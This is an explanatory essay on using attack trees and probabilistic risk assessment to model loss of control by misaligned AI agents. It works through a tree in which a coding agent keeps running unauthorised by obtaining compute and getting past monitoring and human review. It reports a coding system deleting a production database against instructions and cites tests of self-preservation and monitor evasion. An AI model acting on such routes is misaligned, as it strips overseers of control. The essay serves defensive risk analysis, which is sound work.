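# Attack trees for threat modelling loss of control by autonomous AI agents

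## Loss of control and the idea of an attack tree

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an adversary could bring about an outcome that somebody wants to prevent. The outcome is at the top, and below it the diagram branches into sub-goals and ends in single steps. Security engineers have drawn attack trees since the 1990s. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) counts more than 30 related methods, with uses ranging from voting systems to industrial control systems.

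For AI, the outcome to prevent is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. The adversary would be a misaligned agent, meaning an AI system that acts over many steps towards something its developer or operator did not intend.

### What counts as loss of control

The definition above is close to the one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus document by experts from many countries, uses a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible.

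The gap shows in a case where a coding system wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The case fits the European wording because nobody was reliably directing the system at that moment, but it falls outside the stricter one because regaining control was simple.

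Other researchers have set the bar far lower. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an agent loses control when it takes an action the operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. In symbols, with $s_t$ for the state of the environment at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action:

$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$$

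Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ is the set of authorised actions and $\Delta$ is the observable change. Blocked attempts and stated intentions do not count. Loss of control in this sense is easy to measure, but it includes a single forbidden file deletion, which is much weaker than what most people mean by the phrase.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise most of the literature on loss of control for never establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in levels and always belongs to a particular person or group. For example, a team can lose control of one server while the company keeps control of its network. An attack tree has exactly one outcome at the top, so anyone who draws one must first state whose control is at stake and over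 what.

Apollo's answer to the muddle is a scale with three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though still possible, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example.

To build the scale, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and could estimate the cost of 12. They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a 2011 US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. The scale has two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same cost estimate for both, so an enormous disaster that is quickly stopped has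 no separate place on their chart. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so the deviation band has no example from the literature, although the wiped database clearly belongs there.

The degrees are more useful for describing loss of control than for measuring it, and Stix and colleagues say that the boundaries between them are not exact. Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for futures in which people survive but never regain control. Apollo considered this kind of human disempowerment too uncertain to include in its scale.

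### Active and passive loss of control

People can also lose control without any AI system working against them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a passive kind, in which people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop checking because they trust the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a version of this in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

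In active loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control. Someone may have designed or instructed it to do so, or the behaviour may be unintended.

The subject here is active loss of control that nobody intended. An attack tree breaks down an adversary's steps, and passive loss of control has no adversary. But an engineer who approves an agent's changes without reading them passively gives up a little oversight, which makes any later step by a misaligned agent easier. Passive loss can therefore appear in a tree for active loss, as a condition near the bottom.

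### A tree for opening a safe

The best-known example of an attack tree has nothing to do with computers. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, asked how someone might open a locked safe. Part of the tree, in outline, looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so as to open it easily later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
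    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

The root is the outcome at the top, here the open safe. A leaf is a step or condition that the analyst does not break down further, such as picking the lock. The analyst judges how far to go, and could expand "pick the lock" into its own tree if the make of the lock mattered.

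Gates connect each goal to the items beneath it. An OR gate requires only one of those items to happen. An AND gate requires all of them, so an attacker who eavesdrops on the owner also needs the owner to say the combination.

With the gates in place, the tree supports simple calculations. Schneier first marked every leaf as possible or impossible and worked upwards. An OR goal is possible if at least one of its items is possible, and an AND goal only if all of them are. In the sample tree, two attacks remained possible: cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Each is a minimal attack, meaning a set of leaves that achieves the root goal and would fail if any leaf were removed. Eavesdropping would be a minimal attack with two leaves, listening and coaxing the owner to talk. Doing both and also cutting the safe open would succeed too, but with an unnecessary step. *An ontological lens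 on attack trees* (2025) classes such sets as successful but non-minimal.

Minimal attacks matter to the defender because blocking one leaf in each of them protects the root, provided that the tree is complete.

### From missiles to burglars

Attack trees developed from the fault tree, an engineering diagram that traces a system failure back to combinations of component failures. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s, under a US Air Force contract, to analyse the Minuteman missile (*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, 2016). Boeing then made it practical for calculation, and *JFTA-Bench* (2026) describes how it spread through aviation and the chemical industry and became an international standard.

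The procedure has changed little. The analyst names the failure, asks which combinations of events would cause it, and breaks those events down into basic ones. The analyst then finds the minimum cut sets, which are the smallest sets of basic events that cause the failure. The idea of minimal attacks comes directly from these sets. The trees can grow very large. *Towards Formal Fault Tree Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2015) gives 50 to 130 levels of gates for models of nuclear plants.

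Jonathan Weiss, also of Bell Laboratories, adapted the fault tree for security in 1991. Kordy and colleagues regard his "threat logic tree" as the first graphical method for modelling attacks. Its worked example showed how someone could obtain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. The leaves of the tree were deliberate acts rather than faults such as a worn part. Weiss also introduced the first simple way to quantify such a tree, by giving every leaf a value and combining the values gate by gate up to the root.

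Edward Amoroso made a similar proposal in 1994. According to Kordy and colleagues, the name "attack tree" first appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998). Schneier often gets sole credit, but he wrote the paper with three others.

Schneier's article of the following year publicised the name and also gave each leaf several kinds of value, such as cost, legality and the need for special equipment, so that an analyst could find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. Schneier tied the tree to a particular attacker, because the branches that matter depend on who is attacking. Bored graduate students will probably not resort to bribery, for example, while organised criminals may accept the risk of prison. He also treated trees as reusable, so that a finished tree for a safe could become part of a larger tree for an office.

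Schneier's main computing example, a tree of ways to read someone's encrypted e-mail, shows why people found attack trees worth building. The tree showed that key length, which users of the encryption program worried about, hardly mattered, because an attacker had several easier routes that avoided the encryption.

Attack trees have almost the same structure as the older fault trees. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) compares the two and finds the same top event and the same gates, with the lowest nodes called "basic events" in a fault tree and "basic attack steps" in an attack tree. Neither is strictly a tree, since one branch may contribute to several goals. This matters when there is a shared cause, meaning one condition that makes several steps succeed, or several safeguards fail, together.

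### Attack graphs and probabilistic risk assessment

An attack graph maps system states or conditions and the actions that lead from one to the next. An analyst builds a tree backwards from the outcome, but can follow a graph forwards from the adversary's current position. A graph can also contain loops, as when an adversary returns to an earlier position with new access. Kordy and colleagues point out that models with loops commonly have an explosion in the number of states, which loop-free diagrams avoid.

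Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of an accident by combining estimates for the steps that lead to it. If one step succeeds one time in ten and a second succeeds one time in five, both succeed one time in fifty, provided that the second step's chance of success doesn't depend on the outcome of the first.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI safety organisation SaferAI has used this approach to analyse the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Analysts of cyberattacks can draw on a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour and decades of records, but nothing comparable exists for loss of control.

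### An unusual adversary

Salter and colleagues describe adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, which assumes that someone wants to attack. With an AI agent, whether there is an adversary is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for loss of control: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. An analyst can take a burglar's propensity for granted, but has to estimate an AI agent's, along with its capability and opportunity.

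The evidence for loss of control is thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the overall evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade for its quality and direction, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, but they could not tell whether models were deceiving people in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns under artificial prompts. The studies cover models up to mid-2025, so they predate the agent incidents of 2026.

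An analyst can draw much of the tree without knowing whether the cause is a hidden goal or a misread instruction, because a step such as copying data without permission is the same in both cases. *The Missing Boundary* leaves intent out of its definition for a similar reason. The estimates do depend on the cause, because an adversary looks for the easiest branch and tries another when a safeguard blocks the first, while an accident does neither. A misaligned agent may fall somewhere between the failing component of a fault tree and the attacker of an attack tree, and the right estimates depend on where it falls.

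The other oddity is that the agent starts inside the system, with legitimate access. Carlucci and colleagues consider the risk especially high where agents can change a developer's code and infrastructure, and potentially the processes that train and evaluate the agents themselves. Most branches of Schneier's tree involve an attacker who reaches the safe after it is locked. The exception is the person who installs it, and a coding agent inside an AI company is much closer to the installer. The steps that would be hardest for an outsider may already be complete on the first day, and a harmful step may look like assigned work.

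The defender has some advantage here, because a developer decides what an agent can reach and what it has permission to do, whereas a bank cannot choose a burglar's tools. Stix and colleagues base most of their practical advice on this control. Their advice covers the setting in which an agent works and the resources it can reach, and includes the old security rule of granting only the permissions a task requires.

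Carlucci and colleagues doubt that the older methods can cope with such an adversary. They argue that there is no established way to split loss of control into measurable steps, that no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate a rate, and that tests of propensity are too immature to supply the missing numbers. They also decide against using fault trees, because hazards can arise from interactions in which no component fails. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports similar doubts elsewhere in the literature and proposals for new forms of probabilistic risk assessment.

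These objections apply most strongly to a tree that ends in a single probability. They apply less to one that only lists routes and marks them possible or impossible, though such a tree can still omit a route or miss an interaction. The questions are therefore whether attack trees and attack graphs can usefully structure the analysis of how a misaligned agent might gain resources or escape oversight, and how far to trust the resulting numbers.

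## Building a tree for a misaligned agent

Most of the work in building a tree comes before anyone draws it. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) lists eight steps, and the first five set up the problem. The analyst states the objective, defines the top event, sets the scope, chooses the level of detail and agrees on ground rules, such as naming conventions. The last three steps are to construct, evaluate and interpret the tree. NASA wrote the handbook for spacecraft, but the steps also suit an AI agent.

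### Fixing the root

Suppose an analyst makes "the agent escapes control" the root of a tree for a company's coding agent. The rest of the tree depends on how long an escape has to last. If a few seconds are enough, neither a human reviewer nor a monitor that checks finished work can act in time. If the escape has to last a year, both have many chances to act and belong in the tree. Without a specified duration, the analyst cannot decide which leaves to include or estimate them.

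The outcome can be as vague as the duration. Chin and colleagues point out that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI system gained it. A root that just reads "loss of control" therefore needs branches both for an agent that breaks its operators' tools and for one that quietly keeps running, and those branches share few steps. PTC's *System Definition*, a page from a fault tree software manual, warns that a vague top event can make a tree far too large and complex.

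The definition of the top event can change which branches a tree needs. In an early fault tree for AI catastrophe, Barrett and Baum (2016, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*) put a major global catastrophe at the top and deliberately left open what would qualify as one. They did assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity losing control of its future is not a catastrophe in itself. Their tree therefore uses an AND gate to require both that a superintelligent AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity and that it takes unsafe actions. If losing control already counts as a catastrophe, the advantage alone is enough and the branch for unsafe actions is unnecessary.

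NASA's remedy is to write down the criteria for success and define failure as not meeting them. If a cooling system succeeds when at least two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, it fails when fewer than two do. A proper definition covers what happens, when it happens, and the state of the system at the start. According to the handbook, analysts get the top event wrong surprisingly often, in some cases because they never checked it with the decision-maker.

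In *Is my attack tree correct?*, Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017) do the same for every item in an attack tree. Short text labels usually leave out where the attacker begins, so they replace each label with a pair $\langle \iota, \gamma \rangle$, where $\iota$ describes the situation before the attack and $\gamma$ the situation that counts as success. In their example, a burglar wants to reach a room without being seen, and $\iota$ specifies that the burglar begins outside with no keys, both doors are locked and the camera is on.

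For the coding agent, a usable root is that the agent keeps running outside its operator's control for a month. Call this outcome $G$. Its two situations could be:

- **Start:** the agent is running with its normal permissions and its normal share of compute (processing power), and all monitoring is on.
- **End:** a process belonging to the agent has run for 30 consecutive days without the operator's authorisation, and nobody has stopped it.

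An investigator could check the end state afterwards from logs and bills, without knowing the agent's motives. The month is a judgement, chosen to give both automated monitoring and human review a fair chance to work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) assesses whole AI systems, including tools, interfaces and surrounding software, rather than the model alone. This tree should have the same scope, because the same model with no budget and no network connection would need a different tree.

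### Splitting the root and choosing gates

NASA advises analysts to "think small" in the next step. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. The analyst works back along the pipe from there, because someone who jumps straight to a dramatic cause, such as the water company turning off the supply, can miss more ordinary ones.

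The immediate conditions for $G$ are that something leads the agent to keep running, that it has compute to run on, and that the safeguards do not stop it. With one more level of detail, the tree looks like this:

- G: the agent keeps running outside its operator's control for a month (AND)
  - M: it has a goal that leads it to do so
  - It has compute (OR)
    - R1: it uses compute already assigned to it
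    - R2: it pays for compute
    - R3: a person supplies it
  - S1: automated monitoring does not stop it
  - S2: human review does not stop it

In symbols, with $\land$ for AND and $\lor$ for OR:

$$G = M \land (R_1 \lor R_2 \lor R_3) \land S_1 \land S_2$$

The NASA handbook has a simple test for choosing between gates. Items under an OR gate restate the goal above them in more specific terms, while items under an AND gate jointly cause it. Paying for compute is one way of having compute, so it belongs under an OR gate. To run for a month, an agent has to get past human review and meet other conditions as well, so getting past review belongs under an AND gate.

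Joining S1 and S2 with an AND gate assumes that monitoring and human review could each stop the agent alone, so both have to fail. In some companies, however, people review only what the monitor flags, and the monitor cannot stop anything itself. The agent can then get past the safeguards if either one fails, so the correct gate is OR.

Barrett and Baum ran into the same difficulty with measures for keeping an AI system's goals safe. They could not tell whether one failed measure would be enough for disaster or several had to fail, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?". They suggested calculating the tree both ways, perhaps with a probability for each version. That is about the best anyone can do for a future technology, but a company can ask its own reviewers how they work.

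After each split, the analyst should check that the items below a goal add up to it. Audinot and colleagues define four tests for this, which compare the routes that achieve the goal with the routes that achieve its parts. The weakest test requires some overlap and the strictest an exact match. Of the other two, one allows the parts to cover only some of the routes to the goal, and the other allows them to include routes that do not lead there, as long as they cover all those that do.

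The tree for $G$ fails the strict test. Someone could start a long job with the agent and forget to switch it off when its authorisation expires. The process runs for 30 days and the end state is true, even though no goal of the agent's led to it. We could narrow the end state to a process that the agent itself has kept going. We could also add a branch for forgotten jobs, which would be worthwhile if the company worries as much about the cost of running them as about the agent. The narrower root is better for studying misaligned agents.

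A subtler gap appears when an agent runs on its assigned compute for two weeks and then pays for compute for the rest of the month. The agent has compute throughout, but neither leaf is strictly true because neither source lasts the whole month. The analyst could add a leaf for mixed sources. An attack graph would handle the switch more naturally, because it follows the agent from one state to the next.

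### Where to stop

Any of the six leaves could become a tree of its own. Kordy and colleagues describe the usual rule: keep splitting while the new items add useful information, and stop at actions that are easy to understand and quantify. NASA's rule is to stop at the level with the best data on failures, splitting further only where a decision depends on finer parts or the analyst cannot show that an event is independent of others in the tree.

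Under these rules, R3, in which a person supplies the compute, can remain a single leaf as long as the same safeguard covers everyone who might do it. If the company vets its employees but not outsiders, the analyst should split the leaf in two. The exception for independence applies to S1 and S2. If monitoring and human review both rely on the same logs, one gap in the logs could defeat both, and the analyst can see that shared cause only by going down another level.

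Adding detail to a tree doesn't make it complete. NASA states that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst considers realistic. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, see this as the weak point of classical risk assessment for AI. Classical methods assume that analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system will fail, and without adaptation this assumption doesn't fit AI systems in open-ended settings well. Barrett and Baum dealt with the problem by adding catch-all items such as "other seed AI" (AI able to improve itself). A leaf for "some other source of compute" would likewise acknowledge what the analyst may have missed, but nobody would know what value to assign it.

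Software can do only part of this work. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) describes building these models by hand as tedious, error-prone and non-exhaustive. It reviews 20 papers on automatic methods, all of which need a description of the system to start from. In the experience of Audinot and colleagues, real systems are too complex to automate the process fully. They proposed having an expert split the upper goals and having a program generate the lower branches.

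### Deriving the three minimal attacks

Once the gates are in place, finding the minimal attacks is mechanical. In *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021), an attack is simply a set of leaves, and the structure function determines whether the attack succeeds. For an item $v$ in the tree and a set of leaves $A$:

$$f(v, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is a leaf and } v \in A \\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an OR gate and } f(u, A) = 1 \text{ for some item } u \text{ below it} \\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an AND gate and } f(u, A) = 1 \text{ for every item } u \text{ below it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

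An attack succeeds if the function gives 1 at the root, and a successful attack is minimal if removing any of its leaves would make it fail.

Let each letter stand for 1 if its leaf is in the set and 0 if it is not. An OR gate then takes the highest value below it and an AND gate the lowest, so the structure function of the agent's tree is:

$$f(G, A) = \min\big(M,\ \max(R_1, R_2, R_3),\ S_1,\ S_2\big)$$

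Six leaves can form $2^6 = 64$ different sets. For the function to equal 1, the set has to contain M, S1 and S2 and at least one source of compute. There are seven ways to choose one or more sources out of three, so seven of the 64 sets succeed. Four of those contain more than one source and would still succeed without the extra ones. That leaves three minimal attacks:

$$\{M, R_1, S_1, S_2\}, \quad \{M, R_2, S_1, S_2\}, \quad \{M, R_3, S_1, S_2\}$$

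Each new leaf doubles the number of sets, so listing them all is impractical for large trees. Budde and Stoelinga give a shorter method for trees in which no branch has two parents. Each leaf starts as an attack by itself. At an OR gate, the analyst collects the attacks from the items below. At an AND gate, the analyst merges one attack from each item below, in every possible combination. Here the OR gate contributes three attacks, $\{R_1\}$, $\{R_2\}$ and $\{R_3\}$, and the AND gate adds M, S1 and S2 to each.

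The same step appears as a rule of equivalence in *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (2018):

$$\text{AND}(A, \text{OR}(B, C)) \approx \text{OR}(\text{AND}(A, B), \text{AND}(A, C))$$

Applying the rule to the agent gives a tree with three large branches under an OR gate, one for each source of compute. This tree looks quite different from the original but describes the same attacks. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) also notes that trees of different shapes may represent the same attack scenario. Two analysts who draw different trees may therefore have no disagreement. The longer tree repeats M, S1 and S2 in every branch, so a careless reader could count each of them three times.

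M, S1 and S2 appear in all three minimal attacks, so making any one of them impossible makes the root impossible to reach. Stopping the agent from paying for compute removes only one of the three attacks. This analysis shows where a perfect safeguard would do the most good, but not which leaf is easiest to block.

This result depends on the gate between the safeguards. If S1 and S2 belong under an OR gate, there are six minimal attacks with three leaves each, and fixing the monitor alone no longer keeps the agent from reaching the root.

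The compact tree also hides that the likelihood of S1 may depend on which of the three attacks the agent uses. For example, monitoring may be good at detecting unfamiliar payments but poor at detecting extra work on machines the agent already uses. NASA's handbook handles such cases by rewording the item under the AND gate as "B given the occurrence of A". The longer tree allows this because each branch can have its own version of S1.

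### When the order of steps matters

The structure function does not account for order, which matters in some attacks. A sequential AND gate adds this by requiring every item below it to happen in a fixed order. Other names for this gate include priority AND, ordered AND and SAND.

Budde and Stoelinga's example is a pickpocket who relies on luck. The thief has to be walking next to the victim, and then a traffic accident has to distract everyone. An accident before the thief arrives doesn't help. A pickpocket with fast fingers also has to walk next to the victim, but always has the skill, so an ordinary AND gate is enough.

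When a tree has sequential gates, a set of leaves no longer fully describes an attack. Budde and Stoelinga add an ordering, written $a \prec b$, which means that step $a$ must be complete before step $b$ starts. Budde and Stoelinga exclude trees in which two sequential gates require opposite orders for the same pair of steps. Sequential gates also change the rules for rearranging a tree. *An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* has a rule that lets an analyst swap the items under an ordinary AND gate, but it has no such rule for a sequential gate.

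The natural place for a sequential gate in the agent's tree is below R2. To pay for compute, the agent first has to obtain money and then spend it:

$$R_2 = \text{SAND}(\text{obtain funds},\ \text{buy compute})$$

The order is useful to the defender because it shows a point between the steps where a safeguard, such as a spending limit, could act. The top gate should remain an ordinary AND because S1 and S2 must both hold for the whole month, so neither is complete before the month ends. The two kinds of gate can in principle be mixed, since *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) gives the sequential gate a formal meaning compatible with the standard one for attack trees.

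### The agent's goal as a leaf or an assumption

Unlike the other leaves, M is a fact about the agent rather than a step in an attack, cannot be observed directly, and appears in every minimal attack. An analyst can treat it as a leaf with its own probability, or assume it is true and ask what happens next.

Fault tree software can represent the assumption as a house event, an item that the analyst switches on or off. PTC's *House Event*, from the same software manual, explains that switching it on sets its probability to 1 and switching it off sets it to 0. With M switched on, the minimal attacks reduce to a source of compute plus the two failed safeguards. With M switched off, $G$ is impossible by definition.

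The choice changes the question that the final number answers. With M as a leaf, the number is the chance that the agent is misaligned in this way and also succeeds. With M as an assumption, it is the chance of success given that the agent is misaligned:

$$P(G) = P(M) \times P(G \mid M)$$

If the analyst puts M at one in a hundred, the two answers differ by a factor of a hundred, so anyone who reads a probability from such a tree needs to know which of the two it is.

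Making M a leaf helps a company that needs the total risk, either to compare it with other risks or to judge whether better training is worth the money. Barrett and Baum took this approach and gave unsafe goals a branch with three conditions: people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them.

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further and try to measure the motive. They test models for five tendencies: curiosity beyond the assigned task, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI interests over human ones, and sycophancy. They combine the results into a motive score and multiply it by scores for harmful capability and for evading a monitor. As with an AND gate, a zero for any factor makes the product zero. Across 13 models, the product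 correlated at 0.84 with each model's average failure rate in 400 simulated cases.

That is some evidence that the three factors belong together. But the motive score measures how a model behaves in tests, on a scale built from those tests, so it cannot be read as $P(M)$, the chance that a deployed agent has a goal of keeping itself running. The simulated cases also combined the same tendencies that the tests measured, which makes a high correlation less surprising.

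The main argument against making M a leaf is that a very low guess at its probability hides every other weakness. If the analyst is confident that the agent is harmless, $G$ looks negligible even when the monitor is broken and nobody reviews anything. The risk also doesn't average out over many agents, because M is a shared cause. If a company runs a thousand copies of one model, a harmful goal is likely to be present in all of them or in none.

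Assuming M also makes the other estimates more accurate. The chance that monitoring misses a month of unauthorised activity may be small for an agent that isn't hiding anything and much larger for one that is. The tree needs the probability of S1 given M, and an analyst who starts by assuming M is more likely to estimate that. The assumption is therefore better for judging safeguards. Analysts can still calculate a total probability afterwards, stating their guess about M separately so that readers can substitute their own.

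### Attack trees for a deployed agent

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, build attack trees for AI agents in use. Their method, named for "Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment", has four stages:

1. **System analysis.** The analyst maps how data moves through the system and lists the assets that need protection, such as databases and passwords.
2. **Impact assessment.** The analyst selects the likely sources of threat, and the system's owner rates the damage to each asset as low, moderate or high if its confidentiality, integrity or availability fails.
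3. **Attack tree construction.** Each serious outcome becomes a root. Below it are the objectives that must all succeed, then general techniques for each objective, then the specific routes that exist in this system.
4. **Risk quantification.** Each route gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the safeguards already in place.

To combine the ratings, the analyst takes the highest likelihood within each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Across objectives the analyst takes the lowest, because all of them have to succeed. With $\ell_{ij}$ for the likelihood of route $i$ to objective $j$, the likelihood of the outcome is:

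$$L = \min_j \max_i \ell_{ij}$$

This is the same structure function, but with three grades instead of 0 and 1. A table then combines likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

The demonstration uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In the scenario, a developer who runs an online booking business alone lets the agent read customer e-mail, send messages and work on the live database. Van hamme and colleagues found nine harmful outcomes and rated eight of them high-impact. They worked through three in detail:

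| Outcome | Source of threat | Added safeguards | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Sandboxing | 9 | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | Malicious customer | Sandboxing, a list of permitted e-mail recipients, and filtering of the agent's messages | 9 | 3 |
| Disruption of the booking platform | Competitor | Limits on database queries | 9 | 3 |
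| Corruption of booking records | Accident | Read-only database access | 6 | 3 |

Sandboxing confines some of the agent's tools to a closed environment. Sandboxing alone did not improve the data theft score, because the agent had other channels for sending information out and the score is based on the easiest one. The score for manipulating the agent stayed at "high" throughout, since reading customers' e-mail is part of the agent's job. All the improvement came from limiting what a manipulated agent could do, and Van hamme and colleagues conclude that such limits are more effective than filters on what the agent reads.

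The scores are expert judgements, so a fall from 9 to 3 is not a measured reduction in attacks. A high-impact outcome scores 3 even at the lowest likelihood, which is why three different sets of safeguards all result in a score of 3.

The row without an attacker is the most relevant to loss of control. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent drops the word "unpaid". It cancels paid bookings too, customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. Van hamme and colleagues argue that accidents should be analysed as rigorously as attacks once a system can act without confirmation. Their tree for accidents has the same structure as the one for attacks, but unexpected model behaviour replaces manipulation.

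The score of 6 for this accident is probably too high by their own ratings. They rate accidental damage to the records as moderate, but they give each outcome the highest impact rating from any source, so the accident gets the same impact rating as a deliberate attack. With the moderate rating, the scores would be 4 before the safeguard and 2 after. Read-only access would also prevent the agent from doing what the developer asked, a drawback that the risk score leaves out.

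A misaligned agent has no obvious place in this scheme. The listed adversaries are people, groups, organisations and states, and the other sources are accidental, so an agent can appear only as somebody's victim or as a source of mistakes. Van hamme and colleagues also drop any adversary without a credible motive before they draw a tree, which in effect assumes M for the rest. The method could treat a misaligned agent as another adversary and assume M for it too. If M were a leaf in the tree instead, rating it "low" would fix the likelihood of $G$ at "low", however bad the safeguards were.

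Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues of known attacks it draws on, although its layout makes it easy to see where a new technique belongs. They would like data from security tests or operating logs to support the likelihoods. They also warn that their rule may underestimate risk where several moderate routes interact. It can also overestimate risk, because two moderately likely objectives are less likely to both succeed than either is alone. So far they have applied the method to a single agent, and they expect it may need extending for systems of several communicating agents.

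## Calculating cost and probability on a tree

An analyst who has a cost or probability for every leaf can calculate one for the root by starting at the leaves and combining the values gate by gate, as when working out whether an attack is possible. This method is quick, and it is correct when each leaf has only one parent and no leaf affects another. An AI agent is likely to break both conditions, and the resulting errors can be large.

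### The cheapest attack

An adversary can choose the item with the lowest cost below an OR gate, so the gate's cost is the cost of that item. An AND gate requires every item below it, so its cost is the sum of their costs.

In the coding agent's tree, reaching $G$ takes a harmful goal (M), one source of compute, and the failure of both monitoring (S1) and human review (S2). Suppose that using assigned compute (R1) costs the agent 2 units of effort, paying for compute (R2) costs 6 and getting it from a person (R3) costs 9, while getting past monitoring costs 5 and getting past review costs 4. These figures are invented. M is not a step, so it costs nothing. The cheapest attack then costs:

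$$c(G) = 0 + \min(2, 6, 9) + 5 + 4 = 11$$

If the company closes off R1, the agent turns to R2 and the total rises only to 15. Raising the figure for R2 or R3 does not change the total while R1 is open. Each unit added to S1 or S2 raises the total by one, because every attack needs both.

Other quantities use the same procedure with different operations. The following rules come from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*:

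| Quantity | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | minimum | sum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | minimum | maximum |
| Lowest skill needed | minimum | maximum |
| Greatest damage | maximum | sum |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | maximum | product |

Each pair works because the AND operation distributes over the OR operation, a condition that Mauw and Oostdijk set out in 2005. For cost, it means that

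$$a + \min(b, c) = \min(a + b,\ a + c)$$

This is the numerical version of the rule for rearranging trees, so the coding agent's compact tree and the longer one with three branches have the same cheapest attack.

A defender would want to know the cost of defending against every attack, but this quantity doesn't fit because it needs a sum at OR gates and a minimum at AND gates, and a minimum does not distribute over a sum. On the coding agent's tree, adding up the cheapest block for each of the three minimal attacks could count the cost of the same monitor fix three times.

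### From leaf probabilities to the root

For independent events, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities below it. An OR gate takes the chance that at least one item happens, which is one minus the chance that none does:

$$P_{\text{AND}} = \prod_i p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Let M have a probability of 0.1, the three sources of compute 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the failure of monitoring 0.3 and the failure of human review 0.2. These figures are invented too, and real ones would have to come from tests, incidents or expert judgement. The branch for compute comes first:

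$$P(R) = 1 - (0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95) = 0.316$$

Simply adding the three sources would give 0.35, which is too high because it counts the cases with two or three sources more than once. The root follows by multiplication:

$$P(G) = 0.1 \times 0.316 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 \approx 0.0019$$

That is about one chance in 530. If the analyst assumes M instead of estimating its probability, the result is 0.019, or about one in 53.

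The last row of the table of rules would instead give the probability of the most likely single attack, which uses R1 and has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.0012$. The total of 0.0019 also includes the cases in which R1 is unavailable but another source is available. "The probability of attack" in a report could refer to either number. The total is the better measure of risk here, because the company has a problem whichever source the agent uses.

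Small errors in the leaf probabilities grow as the calculation moves up the tree. If every leaf is twice as likely as the analyst estimated, the probability of $G$ is 0.027, about 14 times the calculated value.

### Which leaf matters most

To compare leaves, reliability engineers use importance measures. The best known is Birnbaum importance, which Basgöze, Volk and colleagues (2022), in *BDDs Strike Back*, define as the probability of the root if the event happens minus its probability if the event does not:

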